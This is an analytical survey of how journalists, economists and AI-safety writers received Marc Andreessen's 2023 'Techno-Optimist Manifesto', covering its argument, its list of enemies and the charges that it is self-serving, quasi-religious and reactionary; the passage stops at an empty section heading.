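# How the press, economists and AI safety writers received Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

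## What did the manifesto say, and which passages drew the replies?

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,200 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023, on his investment firm's website and in his own newsletter. Andreessen argues that nearly everything good in modern life depends on economic growth and that lasting growth depends on technology, so people should develop technology faster, including artificial intelligence (AI). His essay is a strong version of techno-optimism, a much older view that technology usually makes human life better and will continue to do so. Replies began within a day and continued into December, from journalists, economists, technologists and people who worry about the dangers of AI. Several of his critics also called themselves techno-optimists.

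### Andreessen and the autumn of 2023

Andreessen first became known as a programmer. He and a colleague wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and he later co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $4.3 billion, according to The Conversation. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few of them will grow very large. Andreessen has backed companies including Facebook, Lyft, GitHub and Twitter. When the manifesto appeared, he also sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company.

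OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year earlier and set off a boom in AI investment, and governments were deciding how to respond. Axios noted in *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) that Andreessen was due on 24 October at an AI forum for experts held by Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Andreessen had already made a case for AI in June in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World".

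Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement on Twitter, was making a similar case more loudly. It dates from a newsletter that four pseudonymous users published in May 2022. Its followers want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little restriction, and they call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. The name e/acc is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and many of whose members work on risks from AI. Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his Twitter profile. He never uses the label in the manifesto, but he links to the accounts of two of the four founders, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* attributed the essay's timing to this, saying Andreessen was choosing a side in a fight over AI that was just taking shape.

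### The argument in order

Andreessen opens with "We are being lied to." The lies, he says, are that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, ruins the environment, corrupts children and threatens the future. He replies first that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over fixed shares and eventually collapses. He says growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that populations in rich countries are shrinking and that resources have physical and political limits, which leaves technology as "the only perpetual source of growth". He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology has caused.

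The manifesto next defends markets as the way to decide which technologies to build. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Andreessen argues that no central planner can collect the information an economy runs on, because it is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices carry that information, and a seller who misreads them either learns or goes out of business. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. He still sees a place for public spending, and counts basic research, welfare programmes and national defence among the things that market wealth pays for. But he opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

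Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In Andreessen's account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, their spending creates demand for new things, entrepreneurs supply them, and prices fall again. To keep this loop going, he advocates accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He insists that the machine "works for us", whereas in Land's older and darker accelerationism, capitalism and technology remake human society whether or not humans benefit.

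The loop's two main inputs are intelligence and energy. Andreessen would get the intelligence from AI and the energy from nuclear fission and later fusion. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. As intelligence and energy make each other cheaper, he expects physical goods to become "as cheap as pencils" and the world to be able to support 50 billion people or more. He concludes that nobody should slow any of this down.

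The argument's weak point is that Andreessen treats technology as a single quantity. He never considers that one technology might deserve speed and another delay, and several of the later replies start from that omission. He also denies that the programme is utopian or political. Meyer (2023) found neither denial plausible in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, because the direction of a society's progress is a political question no matter who answers it.

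### The passages that people quoted back

Early reviewers recognized that little of the manifesto's economics was new. 404 Media called the core of the essay a "mostly tame, libertarian argument". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) credited Andreessen with the makings of a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself, but said he should have stopped there. People who replied to him mostly quoted a handful of short passages.

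One of the passages that drew replies was the refrain "We believe". Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted it 113 times. Andreessen opens paragraph after paragraph with it, so he introduces a contested claim about wages with the same confidence as a remark about courage.

In the most notorious passage, from the part on intelligence, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which AI would have prevented, had people let it exist, are "a form of murder". He reasons that delaying a cure kills everyone who dies during the delay, and that whoever caused the delay is to blame. Meyer asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and where the lives that AI might end figured in the argument. I think most readers would find the second question the stronger objection, because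 counting only the lives saved makes speed look better whatever the risks are.

Taken literally, the word "any" covers even a company that holds back its own model for another month of testing.

Andreessen also adapts a line from the Futurist manifesto of 1909 by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who later helped to write the programme of the Fascist movement. "To paraphrase a manifesto of a different time and place", Andreessen writes, before demanding that technology be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti was describing poetry, which Andreessen replaced with technology. VentureBeat reported that the technologist Tom Coates was horrified by the quotation. Andreessen does not name Marinetti beside the line, but includes him at the end in a list of 56 "patron saints", offered "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The list also includes Ada Lovelace,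 Adam Smith, Andy Warhol, Nick Land, the two e/acc accounts and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel.

Tone explains some of the reaction. Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, compared the essay with remarks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made at a conference a day later. Altman said that a basic income was "not enough", and that developers could not settle the safety of AI in a laboratory, away from public use. Jones judged their positions to be often close in substance, yet Altman caused far less outcry. The comparison is limited because Andreessen's essay included a list of enemies and Altman's remarks did not.

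### "The Enemy", read closely

That list is the thirteenth of the essay's fifteen parts. It begins "We have enemies", then specifies that they "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas." Andreessen then alleges that a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life has run for six decades under twelve names. Four come from environmental and development policy: "sustainability", the UN's "Sustainable Development Goals", "de-growth" (the deliberate shrinking of production and consumption) and "the limits of growth". Three come from business: "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" (the idea that a company answers to its workers and customers as well as its shareholders) and "ESG", the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply.

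The other five, which include "risk management" and "tech ethics", concern danger and how to handle it. "Trust and safety" is technology companies' work to prevent abuse, fraud and harmful content on their services. The "Precautionary Principle" is the rule that a new technology that could cause serious harm should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough. "Existential risk", which Andreessen puts first, is the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

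Axios took the quotation marks around the twelve terms as a signal that these are decent concepts which governments and companies have carried too far. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) allowed for a similar reading of "sustainability", saying Andreessen might mean people who use the word as a nicer name for de-growth. This generous reading fails for de-growth and the Precautionary Principle, which Andreessen later names as enemies without quotation marks. He calls the Precautionary Principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for holding back nuclear power. He leaves open how much of the other ten he rejects, and he never describes a version of tech ethics or risk management that he would accept.

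The distinction between ideas and people also becomes less clear as the section goes on, since a campaign needs people to run it. Andreessen attacks institutions that he thinks are corrupt, experts he says are "playing God with everyone else's lives", and a wish for fewer people and less energy that he finds "trendy among our elites". He describes people who hold the bad ideas as "captured" and says they suffer from *ressentiment*, a festering mixture of envy and rage. Still, he accuses no living person or organisation by name, and he ends by inviting the captured to join him. Smith's summary, "not people, but ideas and institutions", is about as exact as a short one can be.

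Andreessen uses the term "existential risk" once in the manifesto. He does not define it or connect it to AI, and the term also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He never names AI safety research (work on keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm), AI alignment (the part of that work that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or effective altruism. He comes closest when he mentions *Terminator* among modern versions of the Prometheus myth, rejects both "Utopia" and "Apocalypse", and lists "deceleration" among the enemies.

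### What the press made of the wording

404 Media's headline has Andreessen calling "AI regulation" a form of murder. He never uses the word "regulation"; as Jones pointed out on the first day, the closest he gets is "regulatory capture", which he is against. The headline is a fair inference about what he opposes, because a law that slows AI is a deceleration of AI. But it is inaccurate as a report of his sentence, because it leaves out voluntary delay, which he condemns equally, and includes rules that would not slow anything. Thubron's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* came closer with "slowing down AI development is murder". Axios's news summary described a pause "that limits preventable deaths", which, read literally, is the opposite of his argument.

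Other summaries said Andreessen had named people as enemies, when he had named ideas. VentureBeat said that he had singled out trust and safety and tech ethics "teams", and the Axios news summary listed people who work on stakeholder capitalism. The manifesto mentions teams only to praise them. The Axios piece also said he dismissed every attempt to improve the world outside the market, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about research and welfare spending. 404 Media quoted one of the "We believe" sentences and inserted "a16z" in brackets after "We". Andreessen's "we" refers to techno-optimists in general, and although a16z hosted the essay, the firm's standard notice under it attributes such posts to their authors alone.

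Most of these slips make the manifesto seem more personal and more specifically about AI than it is. They matter less because 404 Media also printed the list of twelve names and the "murder" sentence in full, so its readers could check.

### The replies in order

- 16 October: Jones summarised the essay for *Fortune* on the day it appeared.
- 17 October: Axios ran its news summary and its critique, and Meyer replied in *Fortune*.
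- 19 October: Adam Lashinsky, in the *Washington Post*, called the manifesto a "self-serving cry for help".
- 20 October: Bhalla and Robinson (2023), in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In*, attacked the whole outlook as a justification of elite power, while Jones relayed the answer of the AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus that an optimist can still work on the risks.
- 21 October: Smith endorsed the manifesto with reservations, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, discussed it on their podcast.
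- Late October: the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein read it as a lament that a once brave society had gone soft, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed "techno-humanism" as a successor to techno-optimism.
- 27 November: Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) presented as a response to Andreessen.
- 12 December: the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Economist*, compared the split over AI to a religious schism.

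## Why did critics call it self-serving, quasi-religious and reactionary?

### Self-serving

Andreessen profits when young technology companies grow, so laws that slow them down can cost him money. In 2022 his firm, a16z, raised a $4.5 billion fund for cryptocurrency businesses, which took its total for that field above $7.6 billion. In March 2023 it led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, a start-up whose chatbots play fictional characters. When Andreessen published the manifesto that October, he was asking for less interference in industries where his firm had large sums at stake. The headline of Adam Lashinsky's *Washington Post* article called the manifesto "self-serving". The Conversation argued that dropping ethical and environmental concerns would leave people like Andreessen free to profit from their inventions, including some that taxpayers had funded. Andreessen himself began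 his career working on the Mosaic web browser at a research centre funded by the US government.

Axios sharpened the charge by comparing the essay's list of enemies with Andreessen's own companies. The list includes "tech ethics", though a16z has a written code of ethics, and "trust and safety", though Meta, on whose board he sat, employed a large staff to do that work. The first comparison is weak because US securities rules require every registered investment adviser to adopt a code of ethics, and such codes mostly cover matters like employees' personal trading. Meta's staff are better evidence because Andreessen helped to oversee a company that paid many people to do what he called part of a demoralization campaign, and he never explained what they were doing wrong.

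Other critics thought Andreessen was out of touch more than greedy. *TechCrunch* asked in its headline, "When was the last time Marc Andreessen talked to a poor person?" Bhalla and Robinson quoted that question with approval and used the World Inequality Database to work out who gains from growth. They calculated that the world's total personal income rose by $37 trillion between 2009 and 2019, with the richest tenth of people receiving 24% of the increase and the poorest tenth 0.07%. These figures show that people like Andreessen gain the most from growth, but not that poor people would have done better with less of it. Bhalla and Robinson accept that extreme poverty fell, though they call the improvement "a tiny fig leaf".

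Their vaccine example is a stronger objection, because the invention worked and people still died as a result of decisions about who would get it. Andreessen writes, "We had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines." Bhalla and Robinson reply that rich countries hoarded Covid vaccines and refused to waive the patents, which researchers have linked to more than a million avoidable deaths.

A reader commenting on a blog post about the manifesto cited an earlier *Vice* report that Andreessen had tried to stop Atherton, the rich California town where he lives, from allowing just over 100 multifamily homes. His wife warned the town in a letter that the plan would "MASSIVELY decrease our home values". This opposition is hard to reconcile with his desire for "everything cheap, and everything abundant".

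None of this makes the manifesto false, since people with a stake in a claim are often right about it, and hypocrites can be too. Andreessen is open about the link between profit and public benefit, which is one of his main arguments. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because of "their regard to their own self-interest". The essay also leaves out cryptocurrency, one of the biggest bets of his firm, a16z, which an advertisement would have included. Cryptocurrency appears only in the legal notice under the essay, where a16z states that it invests in tokens "in its own financial interest".

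But Smith's remark is about people selling food, and Andreessen was giving advice on what society should permit. A baker loses customers by selling bad bread but may profit from persuading the town to stop inspecting bakeries. Smith himself warned in *The Wealth of Nations* that any new law proposed by merchants and manufacturers "ought always to be listened to with great precaution". Even if inventors keep only a small share of the value they create, as Andreessen says, a small share of a trillion-dollar industry is worth lobbying for. To that extent the charge that the manifesto is self-serving holds up, and it is a reason to check his advice on regulation more carefully than his economics.

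He and his firm have since put money behind that advice. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz announced that a16z would support political candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not. Both founders backed Donald Trump in the summer of 2024. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light national rules for AI over differing state laws. It began with more than $100 million from several donors to spend on the 2026 midterm elections. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) counts Andreessen among the Silicon Valley figures who fund the New Right, the nationalist wing of American conservatism.

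This spending doesn't show why Andreessen wrote the essay, because a sincere believer and a cynic would both have spent the money. But it does undercut his description of techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy".

### Quasi-religious

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, developed the religious comparison most fully. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) called the manifesto "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". He compared it to the religion of progress that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon had proposed two centuries earlier, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a council of 21 to direct the sciences. Friedrich Hayek later mocked Saint-Simon's followers for their "religion of the engineers". In Farrell's view, Andreessen had revived that religion, with the market in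 place of the state and Hayek himself among the saints. He argued that proponents of both versions use the promise of a splendid future to dismiss present disagreements, and treat anyone who resists a small, self-chosen elite as an enemy of progress.

The historian Adam Tooze also heard a Christian statement of faith in the refrain "We believe" and described the manifesto's outlook as an American "faith-based view of history".

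Andreessen invited the comparison to religion with his own language. He brings "the good news", the meaning of "gospel", and writes of "fallen humanity" and patron saints. Max Olson, a sympathetic reader, reposted the essay from Andreessen's newsletter and asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status". The comparison is ironic because Andreessen's "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

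As a criticism of style, though, the quasi-religious charge is weak. Manifestos declare what their writers believe, and Marx and Engels did not use footnotes to persuade workers. By February 2024 the comparison to religion was common. *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024) quotes the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who was already introducing it as "trite".

The complaint about evidence is more serious. Bhalla and Robinson wrote that Andreessen offers only assertion, without proof "or even substantive argument". That is too harsh, because he makes a respectable argument that prices carry information. Some of his unsupported assertions are also textbook material. Pethokoukis (2023), in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, pointed out that economists of very different politics accept the link between technology and long-run growth. Robert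 Wright made a more precise complaint in his NonZero Newsletter, writing that Andreessen's essays are so sweeping, and explain so little, that readers must take him for an authority on everything from evolutionary biology to world history.

Andreessen offers a list of saints in place of citations. It names people but not their works, so a reader who doubts a particular sentence has nowhere to look. For instance, he writes that people invented the Precautionary Principle to stop the spread of civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern. A citation would have let readers see what he had in mind.

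Andreessen promises that anyone who reads the thinkers he names as saints "will become a Techno-Optimist". One of them, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, feared in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924) that rulers would use science "to promote the power of dominant groups, rather than to make men happy".

The American Mind, a conservative magazine, also complained that Andreessen never specifies what he means by technology and treats it as "creative magic". He does define the word, as "new knowledge, new tools", but so broadly that it covers nerve gas as well as penicillin. This breadth also makes it impossible to disprove his boldest claim, that there is "no material problem" which more technology cannot solve. If a problem persists, he can always answer that people have not yet applied enough technology to it. In that respect, "faith" is a fair word for the claim.

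Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, tested Andreessen's optimism against the record. Karpf (2023), in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, looked at the techno-optimists of the 1990s, who had promised that technology would solve environmental problems. Thirty years later, he found some recent progress in clean energy, but the other trends were "somewhere between bad and cataclysmic". Andreessen names several of those earlier optimists, including Kevin Kelly and Louis Rossetto of *Wired* magazine, among his saints. Karpf's test is a good one, but the result is mixed. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries improved enormously, which favours the optimists. But as Ezra Klein noted in the *New York Times*, public policies did much to bring that about, and Andreessen mentions none of them.

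In *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, Farrell connected the religious charge to the charge of self-interest, arguing that Silicon Valley thinking "has gotten drunk on its own business model". On this account, investors prosper by betting on improbable futures and so come to believe in them sincerely. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, extended the point to other writers on advanced AI. They used Andreessen's phrase for AI, "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", to describe people who expect it to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. Such people, they argued, no longer treat AI as a technology at all.

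Farrell also criticised people who worry about AI risk. His *Economist* essay, *The Singularity is Nigh!*, described a schism between two sects, one that worships progress and one "gripped by terror of godlike forces". He traced both to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who predicted that superhuman intelligence would soon end ordinary human history. He compared the rationalists, the Silicon Valley movement that grew up around the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to medieval philosophers disputing the nature of angels. He complained that the quarrel left little room for anything else. At the British AI summit, he wrote, extinction and AI's transformative promise filled the main programme, while other questions went to a side event called the "AI Fringe".

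One commenter on Farrell's essay objected that Yudkowsky's lack of formal schooling and his Harry Potter fan fiction, both of which Farrell mentions, have no bearing on whether he is right. The objection is sound, and Andreessen could raise it in his own defense, although he had called believers in AI risk a cult that June. A doctrine can resemble a religion and still be correct about what machines will do, so the comparison is no reason to prefer one camp's forecast to the other's.

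### Reactionary

A reactionary usually wants to return to the past, but Andreessen also expects his descendants to "live in the stars". Klein (2023), in *The Reactionary Futurism of Marc Andreessen*, considered this combination central to the manifesto. He argued that Andreessen pairs "the reactionary's sodden take on modern society" with a futurist's hopes for tomorrow. The manifesto supports the first half of that reading, because it tells a story of lost greatness. Andreessen writes that people properly glorified technology for hundreds of years "until recently", dates the decline to six decades ago, and wants to raise the flag "once again".

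The political theorist Corey Robin uses "reactionary" differently. In *The Reactionary Mind* he argues that reactionaries mainly defend hierarchy against challenges from below, and are often happy to break with tradition to do so. Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen’s “Techno-Optimist Manifesto” Is Just Old-School Reactionary Elitism* (2024) made a similar case, calling the manifesto right-wing elitism that draws on Nietzsche and Hayek. Andreessen quotes at length Nietzsche's portrait of the "Last Man", a contented mediocrity who wants everyone to be the same. The debt to Hayek is less obvious, but Farrell, following Robin, noted that Hayek gave rich elites a leading part in guiding a system that looks decentralised.

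Elizabeth Spiers, also in the *New York Times*, connected the manifesto with neoreaction, an online movement whose writers, including Nick Land, would replace democracy with rule by a capable few. She also found it "rambling and often contradictory", which makes it somewhat harder to argue that it expresses a definite ideology.

Most critics who used the word "fascist" were thinking of Marinetti. Andreessen's paraphrase keeps very close to the founding manifesto of Futurism, Marinetti's movement in art and literature, which celebrated speed, machines and violence:

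| Marinetti, 1909 (in English translation) | Andreessen, 2023 |
|---|---|
| "There is no longer beauty except in the struggle." | "Beauty exists only in struggle." |
| "No more masterpieces without an aggressive character." | "There is no masterpiece that has not an aggressive character." |
| "Poetry must be a violent assault against the unknown forces" | "Technology must be a violent assault on the forces of the unknown" |

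The Marinetti manifesto that Andreessen quoted dates from 1909, before Italian fascism existed. Marinetti joined Mussolini's movement at its start in 1919, and the programme he helped to write that year called for votes for women and an eight-hour working day. He broke with the Fascists in 1920 because he thought they had become too conservative, but later made his peace with the regime and stayed loyal to Mussolini until his own death in 1944. Andreessen therefore quoted a man who became a fascist, but not a fascist text. The date is only a partial excuse, because two points after the lines he borrowed, the manifesto glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene" and professes scorn for women. Andreessen didn't borrow that passage, but anyone who looks up the source will find it on the same page.

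Some critics read more into the quotation than is there. Vice ran an unkind but accurate headline saying that Andreessen had called an "architect of fascism" a saint. Bhalla and Robinson described him as "envisioning a race of technologically-augmented 'supermen'", but the manifesto's section "Becoming Technological Supermen" recommends technical education, practical skills and working in teams.

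Andreessen's defenders can point to left-wing and liberal names on the same list. Russell was a socialist who went to prison for his pacifism. Brad DeLong, whose phrase "slouching toward Utopia" Andreessen borrows, is a liberal economic historian who worked in Bill Clinton's Treasury. But neither Marinetti's name nor DeLong's settles whether Andreessen is a reactionary, and what he writes in his own voice is better evidence. He counts authoritarianism among his enemies, praises free speech and "enlightenment values", and says that technology does not care about anyone's race, religion or sex. He also writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". The Conversation dismissed that passage as cover for a technocracy built on financial, cultural and military power. This misreads him, because he is explaining where democracies get their strength, not proposing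 who should govern them.

Even so, Andreessen values democracy in that passage for winning contests with autocratic rivals. The essay never describes voters deciding anything about technology. He condemns experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", but Klein remarked that Andreessen's complaint about people playing God arguably fits the technologists Andreessen admires. Klein agreed that regulators had been too hard on nuclear power and that the left has trouble valuing individual achievement. But he worried that contempt on this scale would turn the public against growth, which would make the manifesto "deccelerationist in practice" (his spelling).

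Andreessen's later remarks cast doubt on his praise of democracy. Jacobin's *Marc Andreessen's Manifesto for Rule by the Few* (2025) reported that he had spent the past year invoking the "Iron Law of Oligarchy", the German sociologist Robert Michels's theory that a small elite ends up dominating every complex organisation. Andreessen said the law "basically says democracy is fake". Jacobin took this to mean that Silicon Valley's builders should be in charge. That goes further than the quotation, because a person can believe that elites always rule without wanting them to. Remarks from 2024 and 2025 are also uncertain evidence of what he thought when he published the manifesto in 2023.

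The idea that a minority governs under every system was not new to Andreessen. Two of his "patron saints", the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and the American writer James Burnham, held it, and Burnham's *The Machiavellians* (1943) presents Robert Michels as a guide to how politics really works. Burnham drew the liberal conclusion that freedom survives where rival elites are strong enough to check one another, but in the manifesto the market is the only check on the people who build technology.

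## Who defended it, and what did economists and progress writers accept or reject?

### The supporters

By 18 October, two days after the manifesto appeared, Shopify co-founder Tobias Lütke, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, had all praised it. Two of them had ties to a16z. The firm had invested early in Coinbase, where Andreessen sat on the board, and Sinofsky was an a16z board partner. Their praise is weak evidence that the argument is right, but founders were the readers Andreessen most wanted. He told James Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that he had pictured a 22-year-old choosing between a government job, a big company and a start-up. He said the essay would have been worth writing if it reached "another dozen Elon Musks".

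The two e/acc accounts on Andreessen's list of saints already agreed with him, and in one respect they went further. In their 2022 statement of principles, they said they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, whereas Andreessen writes that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer, supported the manifesto most fully in print. He had published his book *The Conservative Futurist* two weeks earlier with an endorsement from Andreessen, and he said he had yet to find "a sentence or even a word" in the manifesto to disagree with. Yuval Levin, a conservative, was less enthusiastic, but in *For Whom Shall We Build?* (2024) he found "a lot to appreciate" in Andreessen's rejection of despair and passivity.

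Neil Chilson defended the essay's form. In the CGO's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, he argued that a manifesto exists "to sort the sheep from the goats" and not to persuade anyone. That doesn't quite fit this manifesto, because Andreessen promises to "explain" to his opponents why their fears are unwarranted, and some readers, such as a 22-year-old still choosing a career, haven't yet taken a side.

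### What Andreessen said when people asked him questions

Later that October, Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz took listeners' questions on their podcast. In the transcript, StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen is more moderate than in the essay. When a listener asked what "effective pessimism" would look like, he began by conceding that technology "is not purely a force for good" and that people have used nearly every invention for both good and bad. Fire kept early humans warm, and armies used it to burn besieged cities. He wanted to speed technology up and "deal with the issues as they arise". He thought pessimists rarely stay moderate and soon demand draconian policies, and his main example was the restrictions on nuclear power.

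This position is clearer than anything in the manifesto, and it is reasonable for technologies whose first accidents are small enough to learn from. But he did not explain how to tell in advance which technologies those are.

He also conceded that some basic research would never attract private money, and he called the National Science Foundation, the government agency that funds much of it in the United States, "an outstanding investment". He was torn about repeating the Manhattan and Apollo projects, because he suspected that a country has to be highly militarised to run such projects.

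Andreessen's answer on monopolies was less convincing. Horowitz argued that big firms grow slow, as Google did when it invented much of the new AI and then let OpenAI overtake it. Andreessen added that he was "pro market", not "pro business", because large companies ask governments for rules that keep competitors out. He also described most American industries as cartels of two to four firms. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in the essay that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", unless regulation is to blame every time. But Facebook became dominant with very little regulation, largely because people join the network their friends already use.

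Andreessen worried that if a basic income let people stop working, many would end up on the sofa with "Cheetos and meth". Horowitz offered Native American reservations as proof, saying that residents receive about $65,000 a year, but most tribes make no such payments. The Eastern Band of Cherokee in North Carolina does share its casino profits among its members. In 2010, the economist Randall Akee and colleagues found that children in families that received the money stayed in school longer and committed fewer crimes, and that their parents did not work less.

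When Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend the "murder" sentence, he cited the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who taught that people notice a policy's visible effects and forget the invisible ones. Andreessen said that deaths that happen because nobody was allowed to develop a medicine are invisible, but just as serious as shootings. Bastiat's point is good, but the deaths that a delay prevents, which Meyer had asked about, are just as invisible.

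### Noah Smith's shorter list of enemies

Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto as an "uncompromising blast of techno-accelerationism" after the gloomy 2010s. In *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, he then explained what he himself meant by that term.

Smith distinguishes "positive" techno-optimism, the belief that people still have plenty of useful technology to discover, from "normative" techno-optimism, the belief that new technology will make life better. He uses "positive" as economists do, to mean factual rather than favorable. A person can hold the first belief without the second. Smith expects huge advances in autonomous drones, for example, but expects armies to be their main users. Each belief also has a passive form, in which the good outcome arrives whatever people do, and an active form, in which it depends on their choices. Smith holds both beliefs, mostly in the active form and with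 reservations. He thinks discoveries are getting more expensive, China's digital surveillance is a serious counterexample, and human growth has been a disaster for most other animals.

Andreessen moves between passive and active optimism without noticing. He writes passively that the techno-capital machine "spirals continuously upward", then turns to active optimism by quoting the physicist David Deutsch on everyone's responsibility for an open future. Readers could therefore find support in the text for seeing him as either a zealot or a coach.

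Smith agrees that de-growth belongs on the list of enemies, but he removes four other entries. The first is the state, because governments paid for the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the beginnings of the internet, and helped pay for the Covid vaccines. He also defends bureaucracy. Under NEPA, an American environmental law, private citizens can hold up a project in court for years over paperwork, even when the project meets every environmental standard. Smith argues that a competent agency could check and approve projects faster than the courts. He removes monopolies because Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, and Google's researchers did much of the early work on generative AI. Both companies' profits were secure enough that they could afford research that mostly benefited others.

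The fourth entry is sustainability, which Smith explains with a story about a grove of fruit trees. A band of people live on the fruit but can't digest the seeds, which fall to the ground and grow into new trees. Then someone invents a way to cook the seeds. Everyone eats better for a while, and measured output rises, but no new trees grow and eventually the band goes hungry. The de-growth answer is to give up cooking seeds. Smith prefers a second invention, planting orchards, which lets them eat some seeds and plant the rest. He compares the cooked seeds to fossil fuels and the orchard to solar power.

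The story is a good reply to people who think sustainability means living with less, but it depends on the second invention arriving before the last tree dies. Until that invention arrives, the band needs a rule about how many seeds it may cook, and such a rule looks very much like the "risk management" on Andreessen's list.

The podcast shows that Andreessen and Smith are closer on research funding and corporate laboratories than the manifesto suggests. They seem further apart on what should happen when a company does harm. In *A reply to Noah Smith*, Dave Karpf cited Cruise, a robotaxi company in San Francisco. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian and drove on another 20 feet, and the company then misled regulators about it. Karpf expected Andreessen to blame the regulators for slowing down driverless cars, and Smith to want companies that regulators can trust. Both were guesses,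 but they fit what the two men had written.

### "Technology" as one thing

In *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, Matthew Yglesias (2023) argues against concluding that every new technology is good from the true observation that technology has been enormously good on the whole. He had kept abandoning drafts of the article because, until he read the manifesto, he doubted that anyone really made this mistake.

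His counterexamples are deliberately crude. He says drug makers have become much more productive at manufacturing fentanyl, but San Francisco's technologists don't welcome the results on their streets. Humanity benefited from the invention of matches but not from that of cigarettes. He shares Andreessen's anger at the activists who crippled nuclear power in the 1970s, but argues that some regulation is better than none because somebody still has to store the waste. He also finds it odd that Andreessen's list of problems solved by technology includes the internet ending isolation. Vaccines, heating and the Green Revolution in farming save lives every day, he says, while the internet has mostly made people less bored.

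One of Yglesias's readers objected that techno-optimists accept that some progress is bad but don't trust activists and officials to decide which progress to allow. This is the best reply, and Andreessen's concessions on the podcast support it. But it changes the subject from whether technology is good to who should judge it, and the manifesto offers little on that question beyond the market. The market is an inadequate judge because buyers and sellers can agree on a price for something harmful, such as fentanyl.

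Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto who studies innovation, made a subtler objection in *Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimism*. He argued that inventors make progress by noticing what is wrong with existing technology. His example is Andreessen himself, who helped build a browser because he saw that the internet, after decades of existence, was still clumsy to use. Gans concluded that a society made up entirely of techno-optimists would be "a society of technological frustration". Andreessen could accept most of this, since he opens the manifesto with Thomas Edison's advice, "There's a way to do it better. Find it." He would have more trouble explaining why he puts "trust and safety" staff, who also look for faults, on the opposing side.

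In *On the Edge*, published in August 2024, the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver counted about 108 statements in the manifesto and agreed with 84% of them. He rejected others as exaggerations and disagreed with Andreessen about accelerating AI because of the existential risk. The score is evidence against the idea that the manifesto is extreme throughout. But it counts "We believe in bravery, in courage" equally with a claim about what AI will do to wages, so a reader could agree with 84% of the statements and still reject the programme.

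### Do inventors really keep only 2%?

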